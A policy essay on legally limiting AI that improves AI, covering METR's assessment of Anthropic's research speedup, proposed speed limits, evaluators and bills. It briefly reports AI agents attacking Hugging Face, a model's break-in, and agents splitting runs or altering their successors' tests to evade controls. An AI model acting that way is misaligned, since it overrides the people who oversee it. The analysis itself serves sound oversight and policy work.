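Skill at AI research is unusual among the abilities a law might restrict because it can produce the others. A model that is good at AI research can help build one that is better at hacking, persuasion and further AI research. A law could therefore limit how far developers may use AI to build better AI. The extreme form of this process is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same.

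### How the loop works and what slows it

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of AI that improves AI to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965, Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

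The loop can start long before any machine is that capable. A developer finishes a model and gives it to its own researchers, who use it to write code, find bugs and run experiments, so they finish the next model sooner. If that model helps them more than the last one did, the next cycle is shorter still.

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so whether the cycles keep getting shorter depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder. Suppose the first model takes 12 months to build and each new model makes research 50% faster. If each model also takes 20% more work than the one before, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If each takes 50% more work, every model takes 12 months, and the AI's help only keeps progress steady. If the work doubles each time, the next two models take 16 and 21 months, even though the AI speeds up research more each time.

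Computing power is another limit, since researchers have to test their ideas and the tests need chips. One simple model, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, treats progress in software as proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI multiplied the company's research labor by ten but the company had no additional chips for experiments, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. That figure depends on exponents that are rough guesses, but in any model of this kind, extra researchers help less and less if they have to share the same chips.

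Some steps also take a fixed amount of time however clever the researcher is. The parts of a job that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a model takes ten months to build and two of those months go to training runs and human checks that AI can't shorten, making everything else ten times as fast cuts the total to 2.8 months, and even infinitely fast AI could not cut it below two. Anthropic has already met this problem, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

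A company can loosen these limits by buying more chips, or by letting another model review the code, as Anthropic has begun to do. Removing people from the slow steps makes the loop dangerous, but it is also one of the easiest ways to speed the loop up.

### What Anthropic and METR measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was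 somewhat lower.

The company's research tests are more informative than its line counts. In one, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs haven't become 52 times as fast, but comparing models with people on the same task is fair.

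In another project, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

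Models are weaker at judging what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Models can help researchers by spotting mistakes, but they aren't yet ready to direct research themselves.

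METR, an outside organization, then assessed the overall pace of AI R&D at Anthropic. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, hiring and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

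METR's main measure was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

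METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points instead to the computing power used for experiments. Once AI makes researchers faster, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labor and research compute doubles progress, and 45% of that gain comes from the compute. Tadepalli calculates that crediting compute this way brings AI's share below half. He infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no records showing that the company added it, but METR's estimate could easily be wrong by that much.

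If AI is responsible for most of the doubling, it must be speeding up researchers by far more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better software and from the additional training compute companies use every year, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before to account for the doubling. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labor and on experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Allowing for diminishing returns brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, although people are known to overestimate how much AI helps them.

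METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions existed. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore have to take METR's word on the part of the assessment that matters most for predicting what happens next. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may well like to hear that its research has doubled in speed.

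Salvaggio, writing for Tech Policy Press, thinks people have read too much into these results. Benchmarks can include only problems whose answers a program can check, and developers now train models on such problems. Getting better at them may not make models better at choosing a hypothesis or recognizing a dead end. He describes a study in which agents received the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to a 2026 conference, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they kept following approaches that had clearly failed. He also questions the "self" in "self-improvement", since people still supply the goals, the data and the tests that show whether a model has improved.

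Full recursive self-improvement needs abilities that nobody has demonstrated, and Anthropic's own 20% result supports this. But the loop of AI improving AI can speed up a great deal without them, because a lot of AI research can be checked. A training method either reduces the error or doesn't. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models do well. It thinks the most likely near future is one in which AI does most of the work while people choose the direction.

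There is therefore good evidence of a large speedup at Anthropic, but weak evidence that it is exactly twofold, and even weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating. Cotra and Mowshowitz both note that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence or full RSI within about a year, but one doubling doesn't show that another will follow. However, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, so informed people's estimates have lately been too low.

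### Where routine tool use ends

The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, has a program on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, its research director Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. The distinction is hard to make because AI takes over research in small steps.

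| What the AI does | What people still do | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the next lines of code | Write the program and accept or reject each suggestion | Routine for years |
| Writes and runs whole programs | Set the task and review the result | Most of Anthropic's merged code |
| Runs experiments toward a fixed goal | Choose the goal and the score | Better than skilled researchers on some tasks |
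| Chooses which experiments to run | Choose the question and judge the answer | Shown in one Anthropic project |
| Chooses which questions to study | Approve budgets and check results | Models still well behind people in mid-2026 |
| Designs, trains and tests its successor unaided | Nothing, unless they intervene | Anthropic says it is "not there yet" |

A ban starting at either of the first two rows would outlaw tools that ordinary software companies use every day. A ban starting at the last row would spare all current research, but it might take effect only after people had lost track of what the system was doing. The most important change probably comes between the fourth and fifth rows, where people stop deciding what the research is for. An inspector would find this change hard to see, because the same employee might approve the same list of experiments before and after it.

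Counting the share of code that AI writes wouldn't help much. A company whose models wrote 99% of its code could still have people choose every experiment, while a company whose models wrote half might let a model choose them all. Requiring human approval is better, but approval can become a formality. If agents propose 1,000 experiments a week, one reviewer working 40 hours has less than two and a half minutes for each. The reviewer may also depend on a model's summary of what the experiment is for.

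A law could instead measure how much AI has sped up research, as Anthropic's safety policy does. The company reaches the policy's threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic and METR have already shown how hard a regulator would find this test to apply. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document said it was plausible that the company did exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

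METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's later filing to sell shares said the company "may imminently meet" it, and Cotra thinks it already has. All three looked at roughly the same numbers. A factor of two lies well inside METR's confidence interval, and how much of the speed is due to AI is even less certain than the speed itself. If a criminal penalty began at two, a court would have no good way to decide whether 1.97 was over the line.

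Jackson's question about configurations suggests inspecting what a developer has given a model permission to do. A regulator can see these permissions, but can't see whether the model has good research judgment. The law could depend on whether an AI system can start a training run without a person's approval, how many chips it controls, whether it can change the tests that its successor must pass, and whether a person can stop it. These are facts about accounts and passwords, so two inspectors should agree on them, and the developer knows them before the work begins.

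A boundary of this kind might require a named person's approval before an AI system could start a training run above a set size or alter the safety tests for its successor. The rule would not affect code completion. Agents could evade it by dividing one large run into many small ones, so the limit would have to cover the total computing they use. The rule also would not stop a company's staff from approving whatever the model suggested, but the named person would have a reason to read the plan, especially if approval carried liability.

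A ban on AI doing AI research would also block safety research. It would have stopped the agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which is a safety problem. If the law exempted safety work, developers would have an incentive to describe as much as possible as safety work, and much of their research does improve both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful in building the next one. A limit on permissions avoids this problem because it applies to the training run whatever the purpose.

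### Proposals to limit the loop

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter urging action on AI that improves AI. Many of them work for companies that would lose money if this kind of improvement slowed, and some have presumably seen the kind of evidence that Anthropic later removed from METR's assessment. This makes their concern more credible, but it doesn't show where the law should draw a line.

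Representative Greg Casar would shift his focus from superintelligence as a whole to RSI. His new bill would drop the other precursor traits in his earlier one, but it would still need to define RSI. The definition in the last row of the table would apply to nobody for now, while Anthropic might already be in violation if the bill kept the earlier wording, "greatly accelerate".

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes thresholds at which a company would have to reallocate resources. This is milder than a ban, so a mistake about whether a company has reached a threshold would do less harm. How much it would slow the loop depends on which resources move. If a company had to shift a fifth of the computing power it uses for capability experiments to safety, capability research would slow by only about 10%, according to Greenblatt's formula. Halving its speed would require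 shifting nearly four-fifths. But AI systems that do research also need computing power to run. If the rule took away a fifth of that too, and these systems did nearly all the work, progress would slow by a fifth.

Tadepalli thinks his analysis favors rules that restrict research compute. If AI can supply almost unlimited labor, the chips for experiments become the scarce input, and a regulator can count chips more easily than ideas. The rule would have to distinguish running experiments from answering customers' questions, since both use the same machines. It would also help safety only if the company had useful safety experiments ready to run, although agents that can design such experiments make this more likely than it was a few years ago.

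The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, wants limits now rather than at a later threshold. The dispute between 1.97 and two is a good argument for its position. METR needed about a year of scores to measure a change that had begun the previous October, and a loop that really accelerated could go through several more generations while investigators were still arguing about the last one. The usual objection to acting early is that nobody yet knows what to restrict. This objection is weaker here than for superintelligence, because developers already use AI to improve AI and inspectors can examine how they do it, but it is still a strong objection to a ban. An immediate limit on what AI systems may do without approval would be much easier to justify, since it would do little harm if the fears were wrong.

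### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei takes a position between these proposals and leaving developers alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law with five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pace the growth of frontier AI more generally. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first and thinks that advanced AI can be made safe. He first called for the industry to slow down in an essay that September.

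The first two principles mostly extend duties that already exist in some states. Embedded evaluators matter more for RSI than for other risks because the self-improvement loop runs entirely inside the company. The nearest thing to a trial of embedded evaluation is METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, which showed that outsiders with good access can learn a lot, but that the company can keep most of it from the public. If a legal limit depended on such evidence, at least the regulator would need to see it unredacted.

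The most original part is the speed limit, a wait before a new model helps to build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days, and Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days. A wait could give people time to test the new model before it can influence its successor, and it could slow the loop. How much it slows the loop depends on the length of the cycle. The table assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait, so it shows the largest possible effect.

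| Cycle without a wait | Pace lost with 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 4% | 14% | 20% |
| 180 days | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 90 days | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 days | 32% | 67% | 75% |

A fixed wait therefore slows a fast developer considerably but hardly affects a slow one. This suits a rule against runaway progress, because the limit tightens automatically as AI shortens the cycle, and nobody has to prove that research has doubled in speed.

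In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, the next model would take T days to build with the new one's help, and the wait is w days. As long as the old model couldn't finish the job before the wait ended, the cycle would take

T + w(1 − 1/s) days.

If the cycle is 90 days and the new model speeds up research by a quarter, a 90-day wait adds 18 days, which reduces the pace by 17% instead of 50%. Anthropic's 14-day wait adds less than three days, or about 3%. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the 90-day wait adds 45 days. The wait therefore adds the most time when a new model is a big improvement, which is when people have the most reason to test it carefully.

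Suppose METR is right, and a generation of models that used to take Anthropic 180 days now takes 90. Stopping all work for a 90-day wait would restore the old pace. If work continued during the wait with an older model that was four-fifths as fast, the company would still progress about 1.7 times as quickly as before. So even the longest wait Amodei proposes would probably undo only part of the acceleration that alarmed him, unless new models brought much larger jumps in speed.

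A waiting period also can't prevent full RSI by itself. A 90-day wait would still allow about four generations a year, each of which could help build the next, and a 14-day wait would allow about 26. If each of the four made research 50% faster, research would be about five times as fast by the end of the year. The 90-day wait would rule out an explosion within a few weeks, which is the case people would be least able to handle. But it wouldn't require a person to take part, so preventing AI from building its successor unaided would take a further rule about who approves the work.

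Whether the time improves safety depends on how the testers use it. Two weeks is long enough to run a standard set of tests and investigate a clear warning, but it is short compared with the roughly seven months before Anthropic discovered its model's January break-in. The case for 60 to 90 days is that testers could watch the model work on harmless tasks long enough to see rare misbehavior. But if the developer ran its tests in the first week and then just waited, the extra time would improve safety very little.

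The rule also needs to define what counts as a new model. Developers can improve a model a little every day, and if small updates didn't count, a company could avoid the wait by never announcing a new version. If every update counted, researchers could always use the version from 90 days earlier. If better models were doubling the speed of research every year, using tools that old would make it only about 16% slower. The law would probably have to start the wait when training since the last tested version passed a set amount of computing, or when a test showed a marked gain in research ability, whichever came first.

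## What crossing a boundary should trigger, and who would enforce it

A law could require a developer that crosses a line to observe a waiting period, file a report, undergo an audit or get a license. It could also let the developer proceed and make it pay for any harm afterward.

### What each check would catch

| Consequence | Who must show what | When the check comes | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
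| Disclosure | The developer states what it tested and what went wrong | At release, on a schedule, or after an incident | Dangers the developer overlooks, plays down or redacts |
| Liability | The victim or the state proves that the developer is responsible for the harm | After the harm | Harm nobody can trace, or too great for the developer to pay for |
| Outside audit | The developer satisfies an auditor that it followed its plan or, in stricter versions, that the plan is good enough | Usually once a year | Problems between audits, and dangers no known test reveals |
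| Approval before release | The developer shows that the finished model is safe enough | After training | Escapes during testing, theft, and internal use |
| License before training | The developer shows that it can contain a model that doesn't exist yet | Before training | Abilities nobody predicted, and developers who train in secret |

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the timing of enforcement matters. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented it, because the main model was only for internal research. Liability, which California is now pursuing, came only after the attack. An annual auditor would probably have missed the first warnings, which appeared about six weeks before the attack. A duty to report small incidents might have alerted outsiders then, and a license could have required live monitoring from the start of training, if the regulator had known to ask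 for it.

Licensing protects the public earliest but requires the proof that is hardest to provide. Since new abilities can appear unexpectedly, a licensed training run would still need checks during training. Licensing also gives officials the most power over research and the most opportunity to abuse that power.

Some of these checks rely on methods that do not yet exist. In its review of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out this problem with the blueprint's audits, comparable reports and severe-risk evaluations. Congress could order an audit for next year, but the auditor might have nothing reliable to measure.

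### Anthropic's June proposal

In June, alongside Amodei's call for an aviation-style regulator, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that combines several of these consequences. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for the four risks Amodei listed, including loss of control and automated AI research. They would also have to publish summaries of the results and a report on their overall risks at least every six months, and tell the government about any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

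The financial test spares small companies the cost of compliance, which partly addresses the complaint that rules favor incumbents. But it would also exempt a company that earned $400 million and spent $900 million, no matter how dangerous its model was.

Within six months of the law's passage, each covered developer would have to bring in an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk. Anthropic worries that companies would shop for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them.

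The framework describes several ways to block a model without choosing one. In one version, an agency could act if the developer had skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

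Anthropic also lists optional limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court and barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, the evaluator's opinion would become the most important judgment in the system. A developer would only have to avoid a finding that its model was dangerous, rather than convince the government that it was safe. Who chooses and pays the evaluator would then matter more than how Congress worded the agency's powers.

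Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

### The October draft and the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a rival plan in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment after finding in writing that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reports.

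On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

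| | June framework | October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a block | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm threshold | A "present or impending" risk above the same harm threshold |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at its request | A federal court | The Commerce Department |
| What the block covers | Deployment | Release or use | Development or deployment |
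| Outside evaluators | Licensing, pooled pay and random assignment are options | They certify themselves, and developers may pay them | The Commerce Department licenses them |
| State laws on frontier AI | Survive unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides many of them | Federal law overrides many of them |

The draft fits within the June framework, which allowed a court to decide, but it takes the weaker option on most points where Anthropic offered a choice. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm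 of not blocking it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

The word "imminent" may matter more than any of this. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing 100 million deaths at some point in the next few years. The expected toll is a million deaths, but the department might well fail to show that the danger was imminent. A model about to help one terrorist kill 60 people could easily meet the standard. The draft therefore sets a low threshold for harm but a high one for proof, so it would work worst for the uncertain, enormous risks that most worry supporters of restriction.

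Anthropic has a fair reason to want a court involved. Officials could use the power to block models against companies they dislike, and Hashim himself writes that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted Anthropic. The June framework offered a better answer by letting the agency impose a temporary block that would lapse unless a court upheld it. A company the government treated unfairly would lose some weeks of sales, but a dangerous model would stay off the market while the judge read the evidence.

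Hashim credits the draft with good security rules and with ways to handle failed containment and automated research. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the language that overrides state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough". The draft would also never let the department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is a serious defect because the technology's developers think it may transform itself within a year or two.

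The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require evaluators, called independent verification organizations, to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This is the expected-value rule, and thoughtful people who apply such reasoning to extinction have set the acceptable risk anywhere from one in 100 million to 97%. Unless the department chose a limit, the outcome would depend on which organization evaluated the model. The bill also lets the department raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs.

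It handles verifiers much better than the October draft did. A verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That gives a verifier a reason to be strict even when the developer is paying it. But these reviews would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a smaller company could train an equally capable model without a review.

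### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that can't release a model loses the sales but can still use thousands of copies of it for research. A block on release might even make the problem worse, since the public and outside scientists couldn't study the model while it helped build its successor. In May, an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) similarly complained that the White House's focus on testing products before release missed the risks emerging inside the laboratories.

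Anthropic's June framework deals with internal use mainly through disclosure. The six-monthly report would have to cover any internal model substantially riskier than those available to customers. Under the framework, an agency could block "deployment", but Anthropic doesn't specify whether that includes a company's own use of its models.

The other two plans reach further. The October draft covers a model's "use" as well as its release. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as giving a model to third parties, so its authority over internal models would have to come from the power to restrict development. That power plausibly covers a model that writes research code, but perhaps not one that manages the company's computer network, where it could also do a lot of damage. Congress could avoid a dispute over this by naming internal use in the law.

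A block on internal use is also harder to enforce than a block on selling a chatbot, because only someone with access to the company's systems can see what its employees are running.

### The September calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The leaders of three rivals endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

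Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown: the speed at which AI was beginning to improve AI, and the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

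The executives agreed on less than the headlines suggested. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Berkowitz noted that the companies had not yet shown that they meant the same thing by "slow". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

Others doubted the motives of those who did agree. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. The dare is a little unfair, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed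 limit on every company would help preserve its lead. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is unnecessary.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

One of Amodei's commitments did not depend on his rivals. Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). They would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. By November they had started work at Anthropic.

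Permanent access addresses the weakness of annual audits and release tests because the evaluator is present during training. An evaluator in the building could have heard about the messages between OpenAI's agents in May, and would have had less reason than OpenAI's staff to let the tests continue.

The comparison with banks is weakest on independence, because a bank supervisor answers to the government, whereas these evaluators work at the company's invitation. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that, until the companies settle and publish their commitments, the arrangement will be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic supports her point. A law could let an agency appoint the evaluators, forbid the developer to dismiss them, and give the government their full findings. The agency should also move evaluators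 between companies, because people who work alongside a company's staff for years tend to adopt their views.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had a broader objection to Amodei's plan, which would have a few of the most powerful laboratories in one country agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. He doesn't think a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Like nearly everyone in this dispute, he isn't neutral, because his company would have to follow rules written by larger competitors.

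The waiver he mentions would deal with a legal problem. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce usually break US antitrust law, because their customers get less and may pay more. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement of this kind.

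The subscribers may struggle to prove this, since courts generally want more evidence of an agreement than rivals saying similar things in public. An actual agreement with numerical limits would be much easier to challenge in court. Amodei has therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman says safety work doesn't have to wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

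A statute would answer both Gomez and the subscribers better than a waiver would. Elected legislators would set the limit, after hearing from small companies and the public as well as the leading laboratories. Companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring, and antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law.

### If rivals don't stop

An American statute could bind every developer in the United States but not those in China. Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects will overtake them and create a serious national security risk.

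How much room that leaves depends on the size of the lead and the size of the slowdown. If the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its rival's pace, the lead lasts

L/(1 − f) months.

With a six-month lead, slowing to 80% of the rival's pace would use up the lead in 30 months. Slowing to half would use it up in a year, and stopping would use it up in six months. Someone who thinks the lead is essential could therefore accept a mild slowdown without a treaty, but not a long pause. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would slow the rival and make the lead last longer.

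The formula assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's, which may be wrong. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation of American models as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor among several. To the extent that China is learning from American models, slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress too.

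It is also unclear how much advantage a small lead would give. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. In his June essay, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Even if that is right, we can infer little from it about a country three months behind. But if AI research keeps accelerating, a gap of a few months will mean a bigger difference in ability than it does now.

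President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. If he means superintelligence in the usual sense, the second claim assumes that the winner could control it, an assumption Bauschard questions.

### What countries could agree on and check

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China and other authoritarian governments by how hard they would be to reach. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test AI systems before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The hardest agreement would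 require governments to substantially limit the overall rate of AI development or pause it.

| Agreement | What the other side could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow uses | Whether public models refuse to help | Secret military work |
| Tests before release | The results, by repeating the tests on the released model | Models that the developer never releases |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Who approved each training run and how much computing it used, with inspectors inside the companies | Falsified records and small runs |
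| Full pacing or a pause | Large data centers, their chips and their power use | Small sites and better algorithms |

A full pause would be harder to sign than a speed limit but could be easier to check, because inspectors could confirm that the chips in large data centers were off. To check a speed limit, they would have to find out whether a person or a model chose the experiments, which would require access that both governments would be very reluctant to give. Checking a pause that let data centers keep serving customers would require some of the same access.

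China's position is hard to judge. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, and Amodei has since praised the White House for steps toward a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November, neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A hotline requires little trust, and declining to sign a vague declaration reveals little about whether China would accept binding limits that also applied to the United States.

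Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic" at present. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. A simple game in which each country either paces its development or races shows why inspections matter. The first number in each cell is the value of the result to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

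| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China paces, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paced. Promises to pace don't help, because each country gains by breaking its own.

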